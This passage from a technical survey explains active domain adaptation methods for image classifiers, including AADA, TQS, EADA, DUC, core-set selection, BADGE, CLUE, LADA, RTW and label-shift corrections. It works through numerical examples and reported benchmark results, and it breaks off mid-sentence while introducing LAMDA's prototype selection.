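where H(x) is the entropy. The first factor is the odds that the image is from the target. An ideal discriminator has d = p_S(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)), so the odds equal p_T(x)/p_S(x), the weight that corrects for covariate shift. An image with an entropy of 0.94 and d = 0.5 scores 0.94. One with an entropy of only 0.2 but d = 0.1 scores 1.8, so AADA can pick an image with a fairly confident prediction if it looks sufficiently unlike the source.

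Su and colleagues justify the second factor by saying that entropy is a lower bound on the cross-entropy, but an image's actual training loss can be lower than its entropy. A prediction of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 has an entropy of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of only 0.17 if the first class is correct. Entropy equals the expected loss only if the network is calibrated, so AADA still has the calibration problem, though weighting by the odds reduces it.

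The method also needs a moderately accurate discriminator. If adversarial training succeeded completely, d would be 0.5 everywhere and AADA would reduce to entropy sampling. Without adversarial training, the discriminator may give nearly all target images the same high odds. When Su and colleagues trained the discriminator on the digits without letting it influence the backbone, the score did worse than random choice. Full AADA beat that version by 7.6 points on average over the first 25 rounds.

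In AADA's ablation on digits, the odds alone beat entropy alone, and the product of the two beat both. For detecting cars in street scenes, multiplying entropy by the odds raised average precision by 0.5 points with 10 labelled images, 3.1 with 50 and 1.3 with 200. On object photographs, the discriminator gave no visible gain. Averaged over 20 rounds, AADA got 80.7% on the shift from DSLR to Amazon, and margin sampling got 81.3%. On a version of VisDA, they got 79.8% and 80.1%.

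### TQS: a committee with a filter for outliers

Fu and colleagues argue that a single classifier's uncertainty is unreliable under shift, because many decision boundaries separate the source classes equally well and each passes through the target images in a different place. Their method, TQS, trains several classification heads on one backbone from different random starting weights. It adds three scores:

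- The committee score is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The uncertainty score is 1 minus the margin, averaged over the heads.
- The domainness score is a bell curve applied to a discriminator's probability that the image is from the target. It peaks at a chosen value μ and falls off on both sides.

With two heads and two classes, if the heads predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for one image, its committee score is 0.8 and its uncertainty score is 0.2. If both heads predict (0.5, 0.5) for another image, its committee score is 0 and its uncertainty score is 1. The two scores sum to 1.0 for both images, so the choice between them depends on domainness.

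Fu and colleagues prefer margin to entropy because entropy's maximum grows with the number of classes. An image split evenly between two classes has the greatest possible margin uncertainty however many classes there are. Its entropy is only 28% of the maximum with VisDA's 12 classes and 12% with DomainNet's 345, so an image with a little probability on each of many classes can easily have higher entropy.

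During training, TQS also finds the small alteration to each target image that most shifts the heads' predictions and penalises that shift, which moves the boundaries away from dense groups of target images. To avoid selecting near-identical images, it draws each batch at random from a longer list of high-scoring images, with probability proportional to the score.

The filter assumes that the images most obviously from the target domain are outliers. Fu and colleagues checked this on Office-Home with outlier detectors and by eye, and found that outliers got clearly higher discriminator outputs. The assumption looks much weaker for a shift such as clip art to Quickdraw, where nearly every target image is obviously from the target domain. Fu and colleagues intend the filter's bell curve to stay below 1, which requires a standard deviation of at least about 0.4. A curve that wide removes only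 part of an outlier's score, so the outlier may still be picked.

In the TQS ablation on Office-31, removing any one of the three scores, replacing the heads with one classifier, replacing margin with entropy, or dropping the random draw lowered accuracy. A 5% budget on the DSLR domain is only 25 labels, so the ranking of these variants is less certain than the full method's lead over them. At a 5% budget, TQS beat margin sampling by 2.2 points on Office-31, 2.3 on Office-Home and 1.8 on VisDA.

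### EADA: the free-energy gap

Softmax discards some information. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 13, 11 and 10, though the second set is much higher overall. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, use the discarded part, which they measure by the free energy:

F(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the score for class i. It is −3.17 for the first set and −13.17 for the second. They prove that, under certain conditions, a training step on a labelled image lowers that image's free energy. After source training, target images therefore tend to have higher free energy than source images, and EADA takes the highest values as a sign of what is particular to the target.

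EADA labels 1% of the target images in each round. It first keeps the half of the unlabelled pool with the highest free energy, then picks the 2% of those with the smallest gap between their two highest class scores. It also adds a training loss that penalises unlabelled target images whose free energy is above the source average, which brings the domains closer together.

Xie, Yuan and colleagues varied how much of the pool the first step keeps. Keeping all of it removes the free-energy step, and keeping only 1% removes the uncertainty step.

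| Share kept by free energy | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (free energy only) | 90.4% | 72.6% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 91.9% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| 50% (default) | 93.2% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| 100% (uncertainty only) | 90.8% | 74.7% | 86.6% |

Both of EADA's selection steps help, and uncertainty alone does better than free energy alone. On Office-Home, EADA beats ordinary margin sampling by about 8.5 points, and the free-energy step adds only about two of them. In the same paper, margin sampling scored 68.2%, and the uncertainty-only version of EADA, which still trained with the extra loss, scored 74.7%. The other 6.5 points or so therefore probably come from training, not from the choice of images.

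Like AADA's odds, free energy can be high for both an unusual but useful drawing and a useless corrupted file. EADA has no equivalent of the TQS filter, but its mild default setting may limit the harm.

### DUC: unfamiliar images and ambiguous images

A model can be uncertain about an image because the image resembles nothing in the training data, or because it resembles two classes equally. Entropy does not distinguish these cases. *Dirichlet-based Uncertainty Calibration for Active Domain Adaptation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them with a network that predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. The distribution is a Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) per class. Its average is the ordinary softmax prediction, and the larger the sum of the parameters, the more tightly it concentrates around that average.

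The entropy of the average prediction then splits exactly into two parts. Distribution uncertainty is high when the Dirichlet is spread out, as for an unfamiliar image. Data uncertainty is the average entropy over the possible predictions, and it is high when most of them are close to an even split. Two cases with two classes show the difference:

| Parameters | Average prediction | Entropy | Distribution uncertainty | Data uncertainty |
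|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% each | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50 and 50 | 50% each | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

Parameters of 1 and 1 make every split between the classes equally likely, while 50 and 50 make anything far from an even split very unlikely. In each round, DUC first selects the images with the highest distribution uncertainty, ten times as many as it can label, then labels those among them with the highest data uncertainty.

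This method is similar to EADA, from the same research group. The sum of the Dirichlet parameters is Σ exp(zᵢ), which equals exp(−F), so for a given average prediction, free energy and distribution uncertainty rise together. Both methods assume that the scores are low on unfamiliar images, although source training does not ensure this. Xie, Li and colleagues checked the assumption on the shifts between Art and Clipart, where distribution uncertainty was visibly different for target images. They also found a much lower ECE on the target than with a standard network.

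Their ablation on Office-Home compares several selection rules on the same Dirichlet network, with 5% of the target data labelled. The right-hand column shows results when training also includes losses that lower both uncertainties on unlabelled target images.

| Images to label | Dirichlet network | With uncertainty losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| Random | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| Highest entropy | 73.3% | 76.7% |
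| Highest distribution uncertainty | not reported | 77.1% |
| Highest data uncertainty | not reported | 76.9% |
| DUC's two steps | 74.1% | 78.0% |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty beats entropy by 0.8 points in the first column and 1.3 in the second. The extra losses add 3.9 points when DUC's own selection is used. Better calibration does not seem to have made entropy better at choosing images either. Entropy beat random choice by 3.1 points with a standard network and by 2.2 with the Dirichlet network, though the Dirichlet network started from a higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

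### Which budgets and shifts suit uncertainty sampling

An uncertain image usually lies near a boundary between classes, so labeling it helps refine that boundary. This is useful when the boundary is already roughly right. After an easy shift, most target images fall on the correct side, and the remaining mistakes tend to be close to the boundary. After a hard shift, whole groups of images can lie deep inside the wrong class's region, where the model is confident, so selecting by uncertainty misses them.

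A small budget makes this worse. With two or three labels per class, a few near-copies can use up all of a class's labels, and the network has too few target labels to correct its confidence. As labels accumulate, its probabilities on the target become more reliable and a few redundant picks matter less. Prabhu and colleagues saw a sign of this in CLUE on the shift from clip art to sketches, where giving uncertainty more weight helped most in the later rounds.

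Their DomainNet results with MME training fit this account for the easier shifts. From photographs to clip art, margin sampling beat random choice by 0.4 points with 1,000 labels, about three per class, and by 2.2 points with 5,000. From clip art to Quickdraw, it trailed random choice by about 1.5 points at both label counts, while entropy sampling trailed by 2.6 points with 1,000 labels and 5.3 with 5,000. Fourteen labels per class were evidently too few to make the network's uncertainty useful on doodles.

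Whether entropy or margin does better also depends on the dataset. At a 5% budget, entropy beat margin by 1.4 points on VisDA, which has 12 classes, and tied with it on Office-31. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, margin was ahead by 1.3 to 1.6 points on average after fine-tuning, as expected from Fu and colleagues' argument about many classes. That argument doesn't explain why margin led by 16 points on the digits with 30 labels, since they have only ten classes. A more likely cause there is that entropy chose redundant images.

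## Choosing images that cover the target domain

Uncertainty scores rank each image on its own, so a batch can fill up with near-duplicates and miss whole groups that the network confidently misclassifies. Coverage rules compare the images with one another and pick a batch that leaves every unlabelled target image reasonably close to a labelled one in feature space.

### Core-set selection

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed the coverage rule that most later papers use as a baseline, core-set selection. Labelled images cover the pool with radius δ if every image in the pool lies within a distance δ of at least one of them. The rule picks the batch that makes this radius as small as possible:

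δ = max over images x of ( min over labelled images s of ‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖ )

Here φ(x) stands for the features of image x. Choosing images this way is the k-centre problem, which also describes placing k fire stations to minimise the distance from the farthest house to its nearest station. Solving it exactly is slow for large pools, so experimenters usually use a greedy version. It repeatedly picks the image whose nearest labelled image is farthest away, counting each picked image as labelled.

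The greedy rule's radius is never more than twice the smallest possible, but its picks tend to lie at the edges of the data. Suppose five images lie on a line at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the one at 0 has a label. The greedy rule picks the image at 10, which leaves a radius of 5. Picking the image at 6 would leave a radius of 4.

Sener and Savarese justify the rule with a bound. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss over a pool of n images satisfies

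average loss ≤ δ(a + bLC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The constants a and b limit how quickly the loss and the true class probabilities can change as an image's features change. The idea is that images with similar features have similar labels, so a network that fits a labelled image perfectly can't do very badly on its neighbours. The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so an extra label improves it only by shrinking the radius.

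The proof assumes that the network fits every labelled image with zero loss, and it applies to a squared-difference loss, not cross-entropy. Even so, core-set selection beat random choice and every uncertainty rule in Sener and Savarese's tests on small photographs and house numbers. Its lead was smaller with 100 classes than with ten, as expected from the factor C.

They also tested a rule that favoured the unlabelled images on which the network's actual loss was highest, computed from true labels that would not be available in practice. Random choice still did better when the batches were large, probably because many of the images the rule chose resembled each other.

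### Labels spent where the domains already agree

None of those tests had a source domain. Under domain shift, core-set selection usually does worse than random selection. On Office-Home, Sun and colleagues got 69.3% accuracy with core-set selection and 69.6% with random selection. Averaged over four DomainNet shifts with 1,000 labels, Prabhu and colleagues got 38.4% with core-set selection and 39.5% with random selection.

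One reason is that the network has already learned some classes well from the source. In the *Supplementary Material* to the CLUE paper, a network adapted from house numbers to handwritten digits without target labels recognises 93% of the 1s and 92% of the 9s, but only 45% of the 0s and 36% of the 6s. It misclassifies half of the 0s as 2s. A labelled 1 can improve this network very little. A rule that uses only distances has no information about which classes transferred, so it spreads its labels over all of them.

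Core-set selection also depends on the quality of the network's features. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* that it often did worse than random choice on harder data unless the network was convolutional. Their explanation is that a poorly suited network produces features in which the distances between images mean little. The features of a network trained on photographs may be similarly unhelpful for doodles. The farthest image in the pool is also often an outlier, such as a corrupted file.

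One remedy is to give uncertain images more influence over the selection, as BADGE, CLUE and LADA do. Another, used in Regularized Transport Weights, is to count the source images as already labelled, so that target images close to them don't need a label.

### BADGE: distances between gradients

BADGE, the method of Ash and colleagues, represents each image by the change it would cause in the classification head if the network trained on it. The true label is unknown, so BADGE uses the predicted class in its place. The resulting gradient has one block of numbers per class. For class i it is

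gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) · φ(x)

where yᵢ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The features determine the direction of each block, and the probabilities determine its length. If p₁ is the highest probability, the length of the whole gradient is

‖g‖ = ‖φ(x)‖ · √(Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p₁)

The gradient is 0.20 times as long as the features when the class probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and 0.70 times as long when two classes have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46 and three others have 0.02 each.

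BADGE computes the gradient as if the network's predicted label were correct. No other label would give a shorter gradient, so its length is a lower limit on the change that the true label would cause. This limit is far too low when the network is confident but wrong. If the network gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong one of two classes, and the feature vector has length 1, BADGE computes a gradient length of 0.07, while the true label would give 1.34. BADGE therefore tends to miss the same images that uncertainty sampling misses.

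BADGE then selects the batch with k-means++ seeding, a procedure for spreading out the starting points of a clustering algorithm. It picks the first image at random and each later one with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Images that the model classifies confidently all have gradients near zero, so once the batch contains one of them, the others are unlikely to be picked. Near-duplicate images also have nearly identical gradients, so the batch rarely includes two of them.

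Ash and colleagues tested BADGE on 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, all without domain shift. Coverage methods often did better in the early rounds and uncertainty methods in the later ones, while BADGE generally matched whichever was better. With batches of 10,000 images, margin sampling did comparatively poorly and core-set selection was among the best methods.

BADGE's gradient vectors are very long when there are many classes. With a ResNet-34 on DomainNet, each one has 512 × 345, or about 177,000, entries. Prabhu and colleagues argue that distances are less informative in so many dimensions. This may explain why BADGE trailed CLUE slightly on DomainNet but did about as well in the later rounds on digits, which have only ten classes.

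### CLUE: clusters weighted by entropy

CLUE keeps the ordinary features and uses entropy as a weight. For a batch of B labels, it works as follows:

1. Compute the features φ(x) and the entropy H(x) of every unlabelled target image.
2. Choose B starting centres by k-means++ seeding.
3. Assign each image to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average of its images' features, weighted by their entropies.
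5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres stop moving, then label the image nearest to each centre.

The aim is to find the clusters and centres μₖ that minimise

Σₖ (1/Zₖ) Σ H(x) ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖²

The inner sum runs over the images in cluster k, and Zₖ is the sum of their entropies. An image with an entropy of 1.2 affects its cluster's centre as much as twelve images at the same place with an entropy of 0.1 each. If all entropies are equal, CLUE reduces to plain k-means clustering.

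Here is an invented example with five images whose features are points in a plane. The network is unsure about images A and D and confident about the rest, and we can label two of the five.

| Image | Features | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
| C | (2, 0) | 0.1 |
| D | (5, 0) | 1.2 |
| E | (11, 0) | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the objective is 3.69 if E has its own cluster and 9.89 if D and E share one, so plain k-means isolates E. With the entropies as weights, the values are 5.90 and 2.93, so the best split puts D and E in the same cluster.

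| Rule | Clusters | Centres | Images to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | A, B, C, D and E alone | (2.00, 0.25) and (11, 0) | C and E |
| CLUE | A, B, C and D, E | (0.21, 0.07) and (5.46, 0) | A and D |

Plain k-means uses both labels on images the network is already confident about, while CLUE uses both on the uncertain ones. Exact k-centre selection would also pick C and E, because then every image is within 3 units of a labelled one.

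Step 3 of CLUE ignores the entropies, so the result can depend on the starting centres. If the centres in the example start at A and E, then A, B, C and D form one cluster centred at (2.42, 0.04), and the algorithm stops there. CLUE would then label C and E, as plain k-means does. Running the clustering from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest objective avoids this.

The other weakness is harder to fix because CLUE relies on informative entropies. If E stood for a group of doodles that the network confidently misclassifies, plain k-means would have selected better images.

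On the shift from clip art to sketches, Prabhu and colleagues replaced CLUE's entropy weights with equal ones, and accuracy fell significantly. Weighting by margin did almost as well as weighting by entropy. On the digits, entropy sampling picked many 8s in the first batch of 30. CLUE also picked many 8s but included at least a few images of every digit.

### Temperature as a dial

CLUE divides the class scores by a temperature T before computing the entropies, and T sets the balance between uncertainty and coverage. A high T makes the entropies similar, which moves CLUE towards plain k-means, and a low T exaggerates the differences between them.

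Suppose one image has class scores of 3, 1 and 0 and another has 3, 2.9 and 0. At T = 1 their entropies are 0.52 and 0.79, so the second image counts about one and a half times as much as the first. At T = 0.1 the second image has an entropy of 0.58 and the first has an entropy of almost zero. Only images whose top two scores nearly tie still affect the centres, so CLUE behaves much like margin sampling combined with clustering.

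Prabhu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 5 for CLUE on the shift from clip art to sketches, chose 0.1, and used it for all their DomainNet shifts. The validation set for this choice had 482 labelled sketches, nearly as many as the 500 images labelled in each round, but the reported budgets don't include the validation labels. On the digits and Office-31 they kept the default temperature of 1, and CLUE still beat the other strategies at most budgets.

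The benefit fades as labels accumulate. In a longer, 40-round run on the same shift, the differences between methods narrowed at about 15,000 labels, or 43 per class.

*D3GU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule to adapt one network to several target domains at once. It weights each image by its gradient utility, an estimate of how far a label would move the image's features and whether they would move closer to the source. The method raises this weight to a power β before clustering. A β of 0 gives plain k-means, and larger values favour high-scoring images. Accuracy was best at a β of about 4 and nearly as good between 2 and 6.

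Clustering itself contributed little on Office-Home with photographs as the source. Replacing the top-scoring images with one image per cluster raised accuracy by 0.1 points with 100 labels and 0.3 points with 400, gains too small to mean much over three trials.

### LADA: inconsistent neighbourhoods

Clustering helped much more in LADA, the method of Sun and colleagues, which scores an image by how much the network's predictions vary around it. To measure the agreement between two images, LADA multiplies their probabilities for each class and adds up the products. This sum is the chance that two labels drawn at random, one from each prediction, would match. LADA averages an image's agreement with its ten nearest neighbours (five on Office-31), weighting closer neighbours more, and reverses the sign, so a high score means low agreement.

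With two classes, an image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an agreement of 0.82 if its neighbours have the same probabilities, and 0.18 if theirs are reversed. An evenly split image has an agreement of 0.5 whatever its neighbours' predictions are. The image that disagrees with its neighbours gets the highest score, whereas entropy sampling would rank the evenly split image first and the other two equally. LADA can therefore find an isolated confident mistake if the network gets the neighbours right, but not a group of images with the same confident mistake, because their predictions agree.

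LADA then adds the average score of each image's neighbours to the image's own score. This smooths out outliers but concentrates high scores in a few regions. To spread out its selections, LADA takes the highest-scoring images, about 12% of the unlabelled pool, groups them into as many clusters as there are images to label in that round, and labels the image at the centre of each cluster.

On Office-Home with 5% of the images labelled, choosing the highest-scoring images directly gave 72.6% accuracy after fine-tuning, while choosing a diverse subset of them gave 75.3%. On a version of Office-Home with different class frequencies in the two domains, and with 10% labelled, choosing a diverse subset raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.2%.

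In the same experiments, entropy sampling reached 72.7% on Office-Home, and selecting only the images with the highest inconsistency scores did no better. LADA's advantage came from combining the score with clustering, and other scores might provide much of the same advantage. Sun and colleagues used margin, entropy and confidence in the same two steps, and all three improved with a larger set of candidates. The inconsistency score performed best on Office-31 and Office-Home when there were about ten times as many candidates as labels.

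CLUE also clusters, but it clusters the whole pool, so its clusters must also cover regions where the model is confident, unless the temperature is low enough to remove their influence. LADA discards those regions before it clusters. CLUE reached 72.8% accuracy on Office-Home.

### Counting the source images as labelled

Methods that score uncertainty use the classifier's predictions. Another way to avoid well-aligned regions is to look only at where the source images are in feature space. Labelling a target image would add little if a labelled source image is already close to it.

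Antoine de Mathelin and colleagues applied the k-medoids rule to active domain adaptation in 2022. The rule chooses which target images to label by minimising the average distance from each target image to its nearest labelled image, counting source images as labelled. Core-set selection minimises the largest distance, so a single outlier can be chosen for labelling. The average is much less sensitive to outliers.

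Guo and colleagues extend k-medoids with Regularized Transport Weights (RTW), which chooses the images to label and also sets the weight of every labelled image in training. Suppose each of the N target images must receive a total share of 1/N from the labelled images. Let π(s, t) be the part that labelled image s supplies to target image t, and c(s, t) the cost of supplying it, for example the distance between their features. The total that s supplies, w(s) = Σₜ π(s, t), becomes its training weight. For a budget of k labels, RTW picks the target images and the shares that minimise

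Σ π(s, t) c(s, t) + λ Σ w(s)²

The first sum is the transport cost, which is low when the reweighted labelled images closely resemble the target set. The second sum penalizes concentrated weights. It equals 1/n when n images share the weight equally and rises to 1 when a single image has all of it. Without this penalty, a few source images that happen to resemble the target could dominate training, and their quirks or wrong labels would have too much influence.

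For example, suppose all the target images are at one point, with one labelled image at a distance of 0.2 and another at 0.3. The nearer image gets all the weight with λ = 0, 75% with λ = 0.1, and 52.5% with λ = 1. In general, RTW becomes k-medoids when λ = 0, and a very large λ gives every labelled image the same weight.

The penalty can also justify a second label in a place that already has one. The second label doesn't lower the k-medoids objective, because the distances there are already zero. But if the labels are noisy, two of them give a better estimate than one.

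To show this, Guo and colleagues built an artificial regression problem with 90% of the target data at two points with noisy labels. With ten labels, the mean squared error was 0.80 for RTW, 1.09 for k-medoids and 1.07 for random choice. k-medoids labelled each of the two points only once. The problem was designed to suit RTW, and image classes rarely collapse to single points.

### A bound for chosen images

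Unlike the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, the bound that Guo and colleagues prove allows chosen images. Let h be the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on the labelled images, among all those in some class H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_T(h) − L_T(best) ≤ disc(w, T) + C ‖w‖ (√P + √log(2/δ))

- The left side is the amount by which h's expected loss on the target exceeds the lowest that any classifier in H could achieve.
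- disc(w, T) measures how misleading the weighted images are for comparing classifiers. For any two classifiers in H, take the difference in their expected losses on the weighted images and the same difference on the target. disc is the largest gap between these two differences over all pairs.
- ‖w‖ is the square root of Σ w(s)². With n equally weighted images it is 1/√n, so it shrinks as more images share the weight.
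- P measures how flexible the classifiers in H are, and C is a constant that does not depend on the data.

The two terms on the right correspond to the two parts of the RTW objective. If the expected losses change smoothly with the features, the cost c can be a large enough multiple of the distance, and the transport cost is then an upper bound on the discrepancy between the weighted images and the target pool. A second theorem shows that, for a suitable λ, the excess loss is at most twice the RTW objective plus a term that shrinks as the pool of unlabelled target images grows.

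This requires the strong assumption that covariate shift holds for the features as well as the images. The drawings with exaggerated snouts violate it, since a snout length of 0.6 belongs to a dog in the photographs and to a cat in the drawings. Real features can violate it too, because a backbone trained on photographs may place a sketch among photographs of another class, even if nobody would dispute the sketch's label. RTW would then treat the sketch as already covered.

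The weights and the chosen images must also depend only on the features, not on any labels. The features therefore can't be updated with each round of labels, but one set of images can serve several tasks. Guo and colleagues have astronomy in mind, where one expensive spectrum of a star can supply labels for several questions.

The bound gives no usable number because neither C nor the smoothness of the losses is known. In practice, it justifies the form of the objective, but users still have to choose λ. The image experiments use λ = 10.

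### Picking the images greedily

Finding the best k images for the RTW objective is computationally hard, even with λ = 0. Guo and colleagues repeatedly add the image that lowers the objective most, recomputing the shares after each addition. They prove that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible with k images.

The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an additional image lowers the objective less when more images are already labelled. This is fairly obvious for λ = 0, where each target image uses its nearest labelled one. Guo and colleagues' new result is that it also holds with the penalty.

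The best single addition therefore always closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set of k images. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is never more than 1/e. For example, if the objective is 1.0 with the source alone and 0.4 with the best set of k images, the greedy set gives at most 0.62. Greedily labelling 3.2 times as many images guarantees an objective of at most 0.44.

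The guarantee applies to the objective, not directly to accuracy. It also doesn't strictly cover the experiments, where the algorithm considers only a random subset of the candidates at each step to save time.

### Results on frozen features

Guo and colleagues tested RTW on frozen ResNet-50 features. They split each target domain at random into a pool (80%) and a test set (20%), and repeated this five times. The table gives the results on mini-DomainNet with photographs as the target, where the pool had 52,252 images in 126 classes. K-medoids+W is k-medoids with more weight on images near the classifier's decision boundary.

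| Source | RTW, no labels | RTW, 50 labels | RTW, 100 labels | K-medoids+W, 100 labels | Random, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 51.7% | 62.3% | 66.2% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| Paintings | 68.6% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 56.9% |
| Sketches | 50.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% | 64.6% | 46.7% |

With 50 labels, RTW gained 14 to 20 points over source-only accuracy, but part of that gain came from reweighting the source images, which needs no labels. When the source images were paintings, the labels added only 3.0 points to what reweighting had achieved, so reweighting must account for at least 11. The labels made up a much larger part of the gain when the source images were clip art (10.5 points) or sketches (8.2 points).

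Reweighting also makes it harder to compare RTW with other methods at 100 labels. Guo and colleagues trained all the competing methods with "balanced" weights, so that the source images and the labelled target images counted equally. When the source images were paintings, RTW with no labels was almost as accurate as K-medoids+W with 100. RTW's lead of four points on that shift may therefore come mostly from its weights rather than its choice of images. Training on randomly chosen images with RTW's weights would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

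With sketches as the source domain, RTW had the highest accuracy at 50 labels, but at 100 labels K-medoids+W, plain k-medoids and a third coverage method all beat it by more than a percentage point. Across all 12 mini-DomainNet shifts and both budgets, RTW was the most accurate labelling method in 21 of 24 cases. On the shift from photographs to sketches, however, an older method that only reweights the source data reached 28.1% accuracy with no target labels, while RTW reached 27.9% with 100.

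CLUE did worse than random choice in all 24 cases, and BADGE did about as well as random choice. Prabhu and colleagues had found that CLUE did better than random choice, but they fine-tuned the whole network and usually added 500 labels per round on DomainNet, about 1.4 per class. Here the features were fixed, and there was less than one label per class. The difference fits what Ash and colleagues saw without domain shift, where coverage helped most in the early rounds.

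The success of k-medoids also suggests that coverage itself can work, and that core-set selection does poorly because it focuses on the farthest images and ignores the source. With 100 labels, k-medoids beat random choice by more than 10 points on all three shifts to photographs. Its advantage nearly disappeared when photographs were the source.

The other test used OfficeHome-RSUT, a version of Office-Home where classes common in the source are rare in the target and vice versa. This breaks the covariate-shift assumption. With 100 labels, RTW led on three of the six shifts and trailed on the rest.

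| Shift | RTW | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Product to Real-World | 76.7 ± 2.6% | 75.9 ± 3.5% |
| Real-World to Clipart | 45.3 ± 2.5% | 44.6 ± 2.2% |
| Real-World to Product | 77.8 ± 1.6% | 77.1 ± 0.6% |
| Clipart to Product | 72.9 ± 1.4% | 74.7 ± 1.0% |
| Clipart to Real-World | 71.4 ± 1.6% | 72.8 ± 1.8% |
| Product to Clipart | 43.5 ± 2.4% | 44.0 ± 2.8% |

Each of RTW's three leads is smaller than the spread of its results across the five random splits. All methods used the same splits, so a split-by-split comparison might show that the leads are more consistent than the spreads suggest, but the published averages aren't enough to check this. With 50 labels, RTW had a clearer lead of 3.7 points when adapting from Real-World to Product.

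Frozen features also limit how much any choice of images to label can help. When adapting from photographs to clip art, RTW reached 38.2% with 100 labels. Prabhu and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-34 reached 40.6% with no target labels, even though it had more classes to distinguish.

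## Class proportions that differ between domains

A classifier can lose accuracy in a new domain even if the images of each class look the same as before. In an invented example, the source has 900 bowls and 100 vases, and the target has 100 bowls and 900 vases. One image in five shows the object from above, where bowls and vases both look like circles. In the other images, bowls and vases are easy to tell apart.

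Of the 200 circles in the source, 180 are bowls, so the classifier learns to label circles as bowls. It gets the 20 vases wrong, an error of 2%. In the target, 180 of the 200 circles are vases, so the same rule gives an error of 18%. A classifier trained on the target's mix would label circles as vases and have an error of 2%.

Someone who knows the target's class proportions can correct this without new images, by weighting each source image by its class's share in the target divided by that class's share in the source. A bowl gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and a vase gets 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the 180 bowls count as 20 and the 20 vases count as 180. To avoid very large weights, *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also balances the classes among the images chosen for labelling. The classes are unknown before labelling, so the selection relies on predicted classes,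 and wrong predictions bias it. In the paper's tests, both corrections together reduced the number of labels needed by up to 60%. The method assumes that the images of each class look the same in both domains.

If the images look different too, aligning the features can make classification worse. Suppose the target domain has 1,000 sketches, 100 of bowls and 900 of vases, and the network places 90% of the source images in a "bowl" region of feature space and 10% in a "vase" region. Full alignment would put 900 of the sketches in the bowl region, so at least 800 vases would be misclassified. This agrees with the 2019 theorem on alignment under label shift.

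In practice, alignment is only partial, so the damage is usually smaller and can be hard to see. *Discriminative Clustering for Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes a test in which the source had equal numbers of each digit, while in the target 0s were the most common and 9s the rarest, with 0.3 times as many images as the 0s. Two adversarial methods, including DANN, had about the same overall accuracy as source-only training but lower accuracy on the two largest classes, 0 and 1. In plots of the features, images from those two classes moved towards smaller classes.

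### OfficeHome-RSUT

In *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019) built a version of Office-Home to test methods when class proportions differ between domains. They removed images so that each domain has a few common classes and many rare ones, and reversed the order of the classes between source and target, so that classes common in one tend to be rare in the other. They called this version RS-UT, for "reversely-unbalanced source and unbalanced target". Art had too few images to thin out, so RS-UT uses only Clipart, Product and Real-World, which give six source-target pairs.

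Tan and colleagues measure per-class mean accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. In the example with bowls and vases, a classifier that always predicts "vase" gets 90% of the target images right, but its per-class mean is 50%.

They also tested balanced sampling, which gives each training batch about the same number of source images from every class. The table shows its effect on two shifts with reversed class proportions, one between the handwritten digit sets USPS and MNIST and one from OfficeHome-RSUT. None of the methods uses target labels. COAL, their own method, combines minimax entropy with pseudo-labels for the images with the most confident predictions in each class.

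| Method | USPS to MNIST, ordinary sampling | USPS to MNIST, balanced | Clipart to Real-World, ordinary sampling | Clipart to Real-World, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 71.4% | 75.3% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| DANN | 42.8% | 77.3% | 47.2% | 58.4% |
| COAL | 87.5% | 88.1% | 57.7% | 59.2% |

DANN did worse than no adaptation on both shifts with ordinary sampling, by almost 29 points on the digits, but did better than no adaptation with balanced sampling. *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports a smaller gain from balanced sampling with a different alignment method, from 55.4% to 58.5% on OfficeHome-RSUT.

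Tan and colleagues write that seven of the ten existing methods they tested did worse than source-only training on OfficeHome-RSUT, even with balanced sampling. But the averages they report for three of those methods don't match their results on the six shifts. With the averages recomputed, only four methods did worse than source-only. DANN averaged 56.9%, compared with 51.6% for source-only.

### How LAMDA estimates the target's class proportions

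Balanced sampling weights every class equally, which is still wrong if the target's classes are unequal in size. LAMDA, which Sehyun Hwang and colleagues introduced in *Combating Label Distribution Shift for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022), uses target labels to estimate the target's class proportions.

LAMDA looks for a set of images, called prototypes, that is distributed like the whole target set. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a chosen set X and the target set T,

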